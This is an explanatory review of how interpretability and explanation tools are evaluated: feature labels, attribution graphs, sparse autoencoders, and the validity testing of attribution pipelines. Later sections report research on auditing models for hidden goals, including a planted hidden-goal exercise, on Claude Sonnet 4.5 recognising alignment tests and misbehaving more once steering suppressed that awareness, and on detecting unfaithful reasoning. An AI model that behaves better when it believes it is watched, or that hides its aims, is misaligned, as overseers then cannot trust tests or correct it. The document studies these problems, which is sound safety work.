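Some studies treat existing automatic labels as the correct answers, so a system that describes a feature correctly can be marked down when the label is wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model fine-tuned to describe learned features directly from their directions in activation space, without seeing any passages. For the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of learned features. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels for 1,550 other features, on a scale from 0 to 1. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to describe its own features averaged 0.76.

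The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had received a zero and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong, vague or noisy reference label | 43.5% |
| Genuine error by the trained model | 27% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe reliably | 18% |
| Error by the judge | 11% |

In one case, a feature activated on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it as technical terms for computational processes, while the trained model correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts. The judge gave a score of zero because the two descriptions had nothing in common.

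Li and colleagues also count the rarely active features as errors by the trained model, though excusable ones, which would raise its share of the apparent failures to about 45%. Even so, more than half came from the reference labels or the judge. The paper suggests that automatic scores may therefore underestimate the trained model.

That conclusion would need a similar check of the high scores. The trained model learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so it may have learned their typical mistakes. If the reference label and the new description are wrong in the same way, the judge will give the description full marks. Sorting only the zeros misses these errors, which raise the average.

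Li and colleagues also scored each description without a reference label, by having a grader predict the feature's activations from it, as in the ordinary labelling loop. The best trained model had an average correlation of 0.456, slightly above the 0.433 for Neuronpedia's labels. This supports the finding that many reference labels are poor, although the grader's training data also included Neuronpedia's labels. Both correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to predicting about a fifth of the variation in a feature's activations.

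To check the judge, one person chose the better description in each of 100 pairs of results, or called them equal. The person and the judge agreed exactly on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on only 3. The paper's headline figure of 81.25% agreement gives partial credit for near misses. The judge therefore seems adequate for comparing averages but less reliable for deciding whether a particular label is right.

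### Names for groups of nodes

Attribution graphs usually show groups of nodes under a single name, so a wrong name can lead readers to misinterpret the graph. Arora and colleagues automated the naming for their graphs of neurons. Their program groups neurons that depend on similar input words and have similar effects on the output. One language model writes several descriptions of each group's average inputs, and a different one writes several descriptions of its average effects. Graders score both sets by correlation, and the program keeps the best description from each. Another language model then condenses these two descriptions into a short name.

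The researchers tested the descriptions on eight hand-assembled groups. For inputs, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.78 for a human expert's. For output effects, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. But the automatic figures use the best of 20 attempts for each group, which favours lucky scores as well as good descriptions. For output effects, Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote the automatic descriptions and did the grading, so part of their lead may come from wording that suits that model.

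These scores apply to the long descriptions, and the short names seem less dependable. In two lists of the groups for questions about US state capitals, group 13 is named "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other. Group 8 is labeled as suppressing "factual city answers" in one list and "Phoenix Arizona" in the other.

Arora and colleagues also tested the groups by switching them off. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. This fell to 52.7% without the group named "Dallas Texas" and rose to 98.4% without a group that supposedly suppresses southern capitals. Both changes fit the groups' names. But on a question whose answer was Atlanta, removing the second group lowered the probability of "Atlanta" to 26.6%, while removing any of several minor groups left it at about 34%. This casts doubt on the second group's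 name, which the Austin result alone would not have done.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. They removed or doubled the activity of each group and had a language model judge 50 replies for each setting. Without these changes, 28% of the replies were harmful.

| Name of the group | Harmful replies, group removed | Harmful replies, group doubled |
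|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first name predicts the result well, because removing a safety mechanism made harmful replies much more common. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what a reader would expect from either name. Arora and colleagues suspect that the "urgent medication reminders" group is involved in following instructions generally. The names summarise which words activate a group and which next words it makes more likely. They may be accurate about that and still mislead someone who wants to know how the group affects the advice.

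Birardi and Paulo name features with fixed rules rather than with a language model. A language model writes four or five short test sentences related to the original prompt, and the rules name each feature by where it is most active in those sentences. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was active on "is". On the test sentences it was active on "is", "the" and "as", typically just before the word "capital". The rules therefore named it "Say (capital)", which nobody could have inferred from the original prompt alone.

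The researchers tested the names by weakening the groups named after one state, its city or its capital, strengthening the corresponding groups for another state, and checking whether Gemma-2-2B gave the second state's capital. For comparison, they made the same kind of edit to an equal number of random features in the same layers.

| Topic | Swaps that worked, named groups | Swaps that worked, random features |
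|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Each figure for the named groups counts a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of several strengths. The random features also had several attempts, so trying many options is unlikely to explain the gap between them and the named groups. Choosing the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their names, worked for only 4.2% of the state capitals.

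In three of the four topics, the random groups of features suppressed the original answer more than the named groups did. A test that checked only whether the original answer became less likely would have been misleading, because the random groups would have looked better than the named ones.

A successful swap shows that the named features can push the model towards the expected answer when a researcher amplifies them, often to several times their normal strength. It is weaker evidence of what they do without amplification. The names also cover only part of the graph. For the Dallas prompt, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features in named groups.

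## Whether a tool can be useful when its base method is unreliable

Researchers disagree about how much a practical success, such as Birardi and Paulo's swaps, should count when the explanations behind it may be wrong. Some want proof that an explanation method is valid for a stated purpose before anyone builds on it. Others would judge a tool, whatever its base method, by how well it does a task compared with simpler methods.

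### The case for proving validity first

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers usually develop explanation methods in the wrong order, designing an algorithm first and then looking for datasets and models on which its output seems useful. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so there was no standard for judging whether its output was wrong. Researchers also choose which experiments to report, so a method that succeeded only by coincidence may look reliable.

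Haufe and colleagues would start with what people need to know. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model treats applicants unfairly because of their sex. A doctor may worry that a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. An engineer may just want a list of the features the model uses, so they can delete the rest. No existing method can answer all these questions. Haufe and colleagues would have the developer turn one such need into a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, and check the method by proof and on artificial data with known answers. The developer would consider secondary qualities such as stability last.

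Their strongest argument against relying on task performance concerns tools that recommend changes to a model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts a genetic condition from behaviour that the condition causes. The tool will correctly find that different behaviour lowers the predicted risk, so it would score perfectly on a test that measured the model's output. But treating the behaviour would not cure the condition. More tests on the model would never reveal this mistake, because it concerns how the data arose.

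User approval doesn't show that an explanation is valid. Haufe and colleagues cite research in which people accepted an AI system's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. They also warn that experts may adjust their beliefs to fit a wrong explanation, so that their approval seems to confirm it.

Pattern, the covariance remedy for suppressors, now has versions for nonlinear models that satisfy the statistical association property under stated conditions. But Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal requirement captures what users need, and that artificial data can't reproduce every aspect of real data. They also treat the statistical association property as necessary for diagnosing models, which seems too strong. An engineer who wants to delete unused features needs a method that gives credit to suppressors, because deleting one would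 make the model worse.

### The case for judging by results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The reconstruction error fell but did not disappear, and nobody could work out what that meant for what SAEs could do.

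The researchers learned more from trying to use SAEs. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few learned features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. This was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team decided to put less effort into SAEs and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

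Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. It suggests starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes, or steering (adding a fixed vector to the activations or subtracting one), and using more complicated methods only if these fail.

The argument has force because every current base method has known faults, and strictly requiring validity could rule out tools that work. A task result also reflects all the errors in a pipeline, including those nobody has thought to check for. Comparing a tool with simpler methods shows whether an elaborate base method is worth the added complexity, which can't be learned by measuring the base method alone.

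The team acknowledges that the main danger is a tool doing well on the proxy but failing at the real goal. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, so requiring researchers to show usefulness in advance may prevent important discoveries. That is a reason to fund open-ended research, but not to trust a particular tool before anyone has tested it.

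Both sides want tests with known answers, and neither counts a convincing appearance as evidence. They disagree about tools that work for reasons nobody understands, and how much the disagreement matters depends on what people use the tool for.

### Predicting an outcome that people can check

A tool can be useful even if its base method is unfaithful, as long as engineers can test its output directly. Suppose a tool warns that a language model's answer is probably wrong, and an engineer can compare the warnings with the correct answers. If the tool is correct on 75% of 500 new examples, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, whether the tool uses faithful explanations or random numbers. For this test, the engineer needs correct labels, examples that resemble those the tool will be used on, and a comparison with simpler predictors.

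Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a tool in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, for a language model that answers questions using retrieved documents. They made attribution graphs for answers from Llama 3 8B and merged the learned features at each word into one node. Graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and more links, while graphs for wrong answers tended to concentrate influence on a few nodes. They then trained a neural network to predict from a graph whether the answer was correct. Across three sets of questions, the network's accuracy was on average 11.53% better than that of Llama's own yes-or-no verdicts on its answers.

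This comparison favours the graphs because the network learned from up to 500 labelled examples in each set, whereas Llama judged its answers without any training for the task. The graphs also contain nodes for the words of the answer, so the network may partly have learned to tell long answers from short ones. Comparing the network with a linear probe trained on the same examples, or with a classifier given only the answer's length, would help show what the graphs add. Another language model produced the labels, which record whether an answer was correct rather than whether the documents supported it. If Llama answered correctly from memory instead of using the documents, the network would be scored as wrong for flagging the answer.

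*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. The paper's tool represents each sentence of the reasoning both through a small attribution graph and through the model's activations at a middle layer. Training pushes the two representations together for faithful reasoning and apart for unfaithful reasoning, so a large distance between them on a new example counts as a warning that the reasoning may be unfaithful.

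The tool was 69% accurate on logic questions and 77% to 78% accurate on factual, maths and biology questions. On the logic and factual questions, it was 16 to 17 percentage points more accurate than a language model that judged the reasoning from its text, but on maths the lead was only about 3 or 4 points. On logic, its lead in F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was only 1.4 points.

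Shen and colleagues compared their tool with 11 others, but none was a probe trained on the middle-layer activations that their tool uses. The results therefore don't show how much of the tool's accuracy depends on the graphs. The labels are also imperfect, because people assigned them from visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text. A high score means the tool's results match the labels given by those people, who could not see the model's computation either.

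Even a large lead over every simpler method would not show that the graphs describe the model correctly. A classifier built on a misleading graph could still succeed because the activations already hold the information, which is also why SAEs with random feature directions did well at probing. This matters to someone who reads the graph to find out why the answer was wrong, but not to someone who only wants the warning.

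### Suggesting hypotheses to test

A tool that suggests explanations can be wrong most of the time and still save work. If one in five of its suggestions is right, a researcher will need five tests on average to find a right one. Without the tool, the average would be twenty if ordinary guesses are right one time in twenty. The tests must not depend on the same base method as the tool. They also cannot make up for correct explanations that the tool never suggests.

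A Google DeepMind team considers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) most useful for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to find, for example, features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it and use a simpler method.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a form of LRP on 926 failures by small language models in public tests of instruction following, maths, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong word and a better alternative. LRP then divided the difference between the model's scores for the two words among the input words.

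Only about a fifth of the failures were suitable, ranging from 17% in the agent tasks to 41% in the maths problems. A failure qualified if the model had clearly preferred a wrong word and replacing that word corrected the rest of the answer. These criteria exclude many errors that build up over several steps. Among the suitable cases, the researchers judged that a heatmap alone revealed the problem in most of the instruction, agent and coding failures. Many of the maths failures remained unexplained even after the researchers built attribution graphs.

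In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model used a comma anyway. Its heatmap gave the word "commas" in the instruction no score against the comma, while a larger model's heatmap gave the word a score. This suggests that the small model neglected the instruction. Neglecting relevant words was the most common diagnosis in the study.

The researchers also hid the highest-scoring input words and found that hiding about two was typically enough to make the model drop its wrong choice. This is good evidence that those words mattered, but it does not test the diagnosis of neglect, because neglected words have low scores and so are not hidden. A better test would be to repeat or emphasise the instruction and see whether the error disappears. Once someone has thought of this test, they can run it without a heatmap.

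Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. When a larger model corrected an error, the scores in its heatmap shifted against the wrong word, which they take as evidence that the larger model had genuinely improved. But the scores are shares of the model's preference for the wrong word, so they will tend to shift if that preference disappears for any reason, although this version of LRP doesn't force them to add up exactly. The comparison would be informative only if it showed a change in which words get the credit.

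Guo and colleagues used a pattern in their graphs to change the model. In wrong answers, the words of the question influenced one another less in the early layers. The researchers therefore increased the attention between those words, reduced early attention to the documents, and later strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. This gain would be real even if the graphs were quite inaccurate. However, the pattern came from the same 667 questions, so the change needs to be tested on new ones. It also needs to be compared with a simple instruction to read the question carefully.

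### What people do with explanations

Several older studies tested whether heatmaps help people, which neither an accuracy score nor a proof can establish. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied examples of an image classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers to new pictures shown without heatmaps.

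The researchers used three tasks. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, another sorted leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, and a third often confused two species of fox. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer after their third round of training. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| What participants saw in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
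|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 63% | 79% | 59% |
| Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| Plain gradient | 73% | 82% | 58% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 78% | 86% | 61% |
| Grad-CAM (broad regions from a late layer) | 84% | 82% | 54% |

Over all three rounds, some methods helped significantly with the wolves and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues also ran a deletion test of faithfulness on each method. The scores did not predict which methods helped people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though with only six methods per task this is weak evidence of a negative trend. Still, a developer can't assume that a heatmap with a better deletion score will be more useful.

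They suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because a heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. If the classifier compares the two foxes' ears, a person can't learn from a bright patch on the ears which ear shape belongs to which species, even if the heatmap is perfectly faithful.

People's predictions of a model's answers are easier to score than their decisions about whether to trust it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

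With plain gradient heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one that relied on the background, and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. With integrated gradients, the median ratings were 3, 3 and 1, so the sound model and the one that relied on the background were rated the same. Adebayo and colleagues had confirmed in a separate experiment on birds and dogs that heatmaps highlight the background when a model relies on it. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but they did not firmly reject the model. They did reject the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without a heatmap.

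These studies predate most tools for language models and tested only image classifiers. In the more recent study by Kim and colleagues, experts improved on automatic scores, but labels still misled one expert. Experts therefore still need a check that is independent of the explanation.

### Serving as evidence where no other check exists

Auditors who look for hidden aims in a language model usually have no answer key. A model that conceals an aim may behave well in every test, which is the reason for looking inside it. If the audit finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often the tool would have found an aim that was there. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden aim before the audit, $a$ the chance that the tool detects one, and $b$ the chance of a false alarm. After an all-clear,

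$$P(\text{hidden aim}\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)(1-b)}$$

Suppose the probability of a hidden aim is 10% before the audit, and the tool's false-alarm rate is 10%. An all-clear report looks the same to the auditors whatever the tool's detection rate, but it lowers the probability to 1.2% if the tool detects 90% of hidden aims, to 5.8% if it detects half, and not at all if it detects only 10%.

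The need for validity is therefore hardest to avoid in auditing. An engineer can measure an error detector's accuracy on real answers, and a researcher can test a hypothesis with an experiment. Auditors can't measure $a$ on the model they are auditing, so they have to get its value from elsewhere.

Google DeepMind points to one possible source of evidence, an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. SAEs have helped to extract a hidden goal, and repeating such exercises with many models would give a detection rate. But the rate would apply only to goals that researchers planted, and a goal that arose in ordinary training might leave different traces. Detectors can transfer poorly even between subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained their tool on maths and tested it on other subjects,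 or the reverse, it mostly kept less than half of the F1 score of a tool trained on the subject being tested. A good score on planted goals can't show whether they are a fair stand-in for real ones, which is the kind of question that Haufe and colleagues want answered first.

A tool's positive findings are easier to check than an all-clear, which gives auditors nothing specific to test. If a tool suggests that a model is pursuing a particular aim, auditors can test this without the tool by designing situations in which that aim would change the model's behaviour.

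An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, shows how difficult this can be even with a simple tool. The model's rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

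The result is a good reason to distrust the 0%, but 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The true rate could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness, or lower, because changing the activations could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work. Steering was better than the SAEs at changing the model's behaviour, but that doesn't show how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

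Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, expects no general solution soon. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, but he still argues for interpretability work that helps with specific safety problems. These views are consistent because a tool with a modest detection rate can add to other evidence, as long as nobody concludes that a model is safe just because the tool found nothing.

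## How to test an explanation pipeline before relying on it

A team can measure much of a pipeline's error before anyone relies on its output. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a weak pipeline tends to fail early. If a pipeline fails a test, the results may still support a narrower claim.

### State the claim and the quantity it needs

A bright patch on a heatmap can prompt several claims, and each needs a different test. Testing "the classifier uses the watermark" requires adding the watermark and measuring how the output changes. "The watermark predicts the label" can be checked from the data alone. Testing "these ten columns are enough" requires training a new model on only those columns.

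*Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) compared six ways of scoring the words in a text, using three definitions of an important word. A word could count as important because the prediction changes when you slightly alter its numerical representation, erase it, or block the model's attention to it. Each definition also supplied a test of faithfulness, and methods tended to do best on the test that matched their own definition. Plain gradients did well on small changes, integrated gradients on erasure, and attention scores on blocked attention. A team that chooses its test after seeing the scores can therefore make its preferred method look the most faithful.

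Before running any tests, the team should write down the claim, which measurement would support it, and what result would make them abandon it. This takes almost no effort, but it won't help if the claim is irrelevant to the decision someone has to make.

The data also need a quick check. Seth and colleagues built software that grades a dataset before any circuit search begins. Among other things, it checks whether the model usually answers correctly and whether the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads). If the lengths differ, a patching program may compare activations that belong to different words.

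### Run null baselines

A null baseline repeats the analysis with the important part randomised or removed. Earlier examples include sparse autoencoders with frozen directions and heatmaps from networks with random weights. The team should run the whole pipeline this way, including the grouping and labelling, because a later step can produce a convincing result from meaningless scores.

For a circuit, the simplest baseline is a random set of components of the same size. If $k$ of $n$ random circuits do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

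$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 19 random circuits, the smallest possible p-value is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. These comparisons take little compute because random circuits can be generated without a search.

Comparisons with random circuits are easy to pass. A random circuit will usually leave out something essential, such as the components that read the names in a prompt, so almost any sensible selection will beat it. The size of the advantage is more informative than the fact that it exists. On the indirect-object task, Seth and colleagues found that a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 7.2 times as high as random circuits of the same size, while one in Gemma-2-2B scored only 1.2 times as high.

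### Plant a known answer, with decoys

Null baselines show whether a pipeline responds to the model at all. To find out how often the pipeline's conclusions are right, the team needs models whose correct explanations it already knows. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researchers insert into the training texts a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top.

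This measures detections but not false alarms, so a method that highlights every unusual word would pass. The training data also need a decoy that is just as conspicuous but unrelated to the label. For pictures, the team could put logo A mostly on dogs and logo B equally often on dogs and cats. The logos should swap roles in half of the models, so that a difference in brightness or shape can't decide the result. The team should then edit the pictures to confirm that each model uses the logo linked to the label and ignores the decoy.

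Testing on a small number of models leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the tool finds the planted logo in 18 of 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. Even if it never flags the decoy, its false-alarm rate could still be considerable, since a tool with a true rate of 14% would produce no false alarms in 20 models about 5% of the time. If 20% of suspicious cues are real shortcuts and the tool detects 90% of them, a 14% false-alarm rate would mean that only 62% of its flags are correct.

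This test takes more compute than most because each planted answer requires training or fine-tuning a model. A tool that passes may still miss natural shortcuts, which may be subtler or spread over many features.

### Compare the approximation with the exact score

Many pipelines use a fast approximation because calculating exact scores for every component would take too long. The team can still calculate exact scores for a sample of components. It can use many more steps for integrated gradients and many more samples for sampled SHAP values. For attribution patching, it can actually patch the chosen connections.

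A sample for testing a circuit works better if it includes every connection in the circuit, the connections that narrowly missed the threshold, and a random selection of the rest. The first two groups show whether approximation errors changed which connections were included in the circuit. A purely random sample would mostly compare small numbers with other small numbers, because nearly all connections have almost no effect.

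The random sample is meant to catch important connections that the approximation scored close to zero, as happens when an attention head is saturated. But finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. If 1% of the discarded connections were important, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. In a model with several hundred thousand connections, that 1% would be several thousand. The team should therefore also sample connections where this error is likely, such as those feeding the queries and keys of saturated heads.

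Even exact scores can miss part of a mechanism. If either of two attention heads can supply the right name, removing just one may have no effect, and both then get an exact score of zero. Patching components in groups can reveal this, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

### Resample the data

Resampling shows whether another sample of data would have led to the same conclusion. The team resamples the original prompts with replacement many times, reruns the entire pipeline on each new dataset and compares the resulting circuits.

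Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples before anyone reports a circuit as stable. At 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. Researchers whose circuits fall short should report that the structure may be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and say that a principled one needs wider discussion.

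One difficulty with a fixed threshold is that large circuits overlap by chance. If each search kept a random share $q$ of the components, the expected overlap would be roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{q}{2-q}$$

A search that kept a random 90% of components would score about 0.82 and pass. Seth and colleagues report overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across six models and two tasks, but their circuits kept about 70% of the components, which would give an overlap of 0.54 by chance. They also used only three resamples. Their results are better than chance but don't meet the proposed standard, and they aren't comparable with an overlap of 0.8 between circuits that keep a tiny fraction of a model's connections.

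Resampling tests whether the team could repeat its result, not whether the result is right. A biased method can easily pass this test because it makes the same errors in every sample.

### Check that the prediction stayed the same

Researchers often measure the stability of heatmaps by changing a picture slightly and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If the change alters the model's answer, the heatmap should change too, because it now explains a different answer.

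Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measured how often this happens. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to pictures, then counted only the pairs of original and altered pictures for which the classifier's top answer stayed the same. They report that without this condition, up to 99% of the pairs would have been ones where the prediction changed.

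That figure is an extreme case because it comes largely from classifiers that were not fitted to the test pictures. For example, classifiers trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes were tested on tiny pictures from another collection, enlarged to seven times their width. On ImageNet itself, 63% of pairs kept the same prediction on average. The paper's averages are also hard to reconcile, since those for each type of alteration imply that about 13% of pairs kept their prediction overall, while those for each dataset imply about 35%. Still, more than a third of the ImageNet comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions, which is enough to distort a stability score.

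Filtering by the top answer only partly solves the problem. A classifier's confidence in "dog" might fall from 95% to 40% while "dog" remains its top answer, and a faithful heatmap could change a lot in response. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar leave a stricter filter to future work.

Their ranking of methods also shows why stability is a poor reason to choose one. Grad-CAM was the most stable on every dataset. On ImageNet, the average rank correlation between its heatmaps before and after an alteration was 0.93, compared with 0.21 for integrated gradients. (The paper rescales these correlations to run from 0 to 1, so the 0.21 appears there as 0.60.) But Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 cells, and enlarges it, which smooths out small changes whether or not the heatmap is right.

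The comparison also matched heatmaps pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation or shift. A heatmap that correctly moved with a dog to its new position would therefore score worse than one that never changed, which would get a perfect score. A fairer test would reverse the rotation or shift in the second heatmap before comparing the two.

### Vary the baseline, the ablation and the aggregation

The next test varies the team's own choices, which resampling keeps fixed. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues showed that changing the integrated gradients baseline from zeros to an average can change the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

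Circuits can be just as sensitive. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. In GPT-2 small, they also created contrasting prompts by adding random noise to the model's representation of the words. Changing the amount of noise changed the circuits, and their overlap varied most at a moderate noise level of about 0.2.

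Only some of these differences are errors. The random seed and the number of integration steps shouldn't matter, so a result that depends on them is unreliable. Changing the baseline or ablation changes the question, so a different answer may be correct. To separate these cases, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of an absent feature, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement counts as a real conflict between the methods only if all of these match.

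The team should report every configuration it tried, because picking the best of 24 makes it more likely that errors made the chosen result look good by chance. If the finding appears under only one type of ablation, the claim should name that type. Comparing configurations will not reveal an error they all share.

### Intervene on the original model

By this point the team knows whether its result is repeatable, but it also needs evidence that doesn't come from the explanation method. The best source is an experiment on the original model, such as pasting in the watermark or changing a component's activity, with a matched control. The experiment should use new examples, because the team chose the component partly from its results on the old ones, which may exaggerate its effect.

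Researchers often use a deletion metric as an easier substitute. It measures how far performance falls when the highest-scoring features are removed, and it can give the wrong answer in several ways.

Deletion metrics favor explanations that give suppressors high scores, because the model predicts worse without these features. The metrics are suitable for testing whether the model uses a feature, but misleading for testing whether the feature is related to the target.

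Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, which may confuse a classifier regardless of which parts are deleted. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that this confusion can account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness. If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points when the highest-scoring pixels are deleted and by 25 when the same number of random pixels are deleted, only 5 points reflect the choice of pixels.

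A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. LIME and SHAP query the model with unnatural inputs, so a developer can build the model to detect those inputs and behave differently on them.

To fix this, Hooker and colleagues also delete the features from the training data and retrain the model, so that inputs with deleted features resemble those it was trained on. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests whether a new model needs the features rather than whether the original model used them. If a table contains two copies of a column, deleting the one the original model uses will not make the retrained model less accurate, because it can use the other copy. The test would then suggest that the original model didn't need a column it relied on completely.

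### Do not expect faithfulness metrics to agree

A team might hope to avoid these problems by using several metrics. Klein, Lüth and colleagues examined this in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their comparison, LATEC, applied 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods, with different models and both two- and three-dimensional data. Eleven of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness and six robustness (similar to stability), and the other three measured how concise a heatmap was.

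The researchers ranked the methods by each metric, then tested whether each method's ranks were more consistent across metrics than random rankings would be. The table shows how often each method passed this test across nine combinations of image model and dataset. Random rankings would pass about 10% of the time.

| Explanation method | Faithfulness metrics consistent | Robustness metrics consistent |
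|---|---|---|
| LRP | 22% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 33% | 11% |
| LIME | 56% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 67% | 56% |
| Kernel SHAP | 78% | 100% |
| Expected gradients (Gradient SHAP) | 100% | 33% |

The type of model and the dataset made little difference to the amount of disagreement. For some methods, a researcher could have reached a very different ranking by using another faithfulness metric, and for integrated gradients this was usually the case.

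Agreement among metrics that a method is poor can be misleading. Most faithfulness metrics alter parts of the picture, so they may share the errors that unnatural inputs cause. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and combining their rankings rather than their raw scores, which suits a general comparison of methods. A team with a specific claim would learn more from one experiment that measures the quantity that claim depends on.

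Circuit metrics give similarly conflicting results. Seth and colleagues scored 12 circuits in two ways: by replacing the signals from outside each circuit with signals from a contrasting prompt, and by setting the outputs of components outside the circuit to zero. Each circuit recovered at least 91% of the model's normal preference in the first test, but between 24% and 100% in the second.

Some software also limits scores to between 0 and 1, which can hide a serious failure. One circuit of individual neurons in Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.35 because in isolation it favoured the wrong name. The limit would have changed this score to 0.

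### Compare the whole tool with a simple alternative

The last test measures how well the complete tool does its job on cases not used to build it, without evaluating the explanation itself. Testers should compare the result with that of the simplest method that could do the same job.

Seth and colleagues give an example where this changes the conclusion. They used different methods to choose the least important 30% of units in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, removed those units, and tested the model on yes-or-no questions.

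| How the researchers chose what to remove | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 75.5% |
| Taylor score, a standard gradient-based pruning method | 77.5% |
| IBCircuit, which learns a circuit by training a mask | 74.4% |
| EAP-IG circuit | 43.1% |
| Random choice | 39.2% |

The EAP-IG circuit did better than random selection, but the resulting model was still less accurate than a coin toss. The standard pruning method did best. Across ten selection methods, those with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, so the negative relationship may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a tool will be useful.

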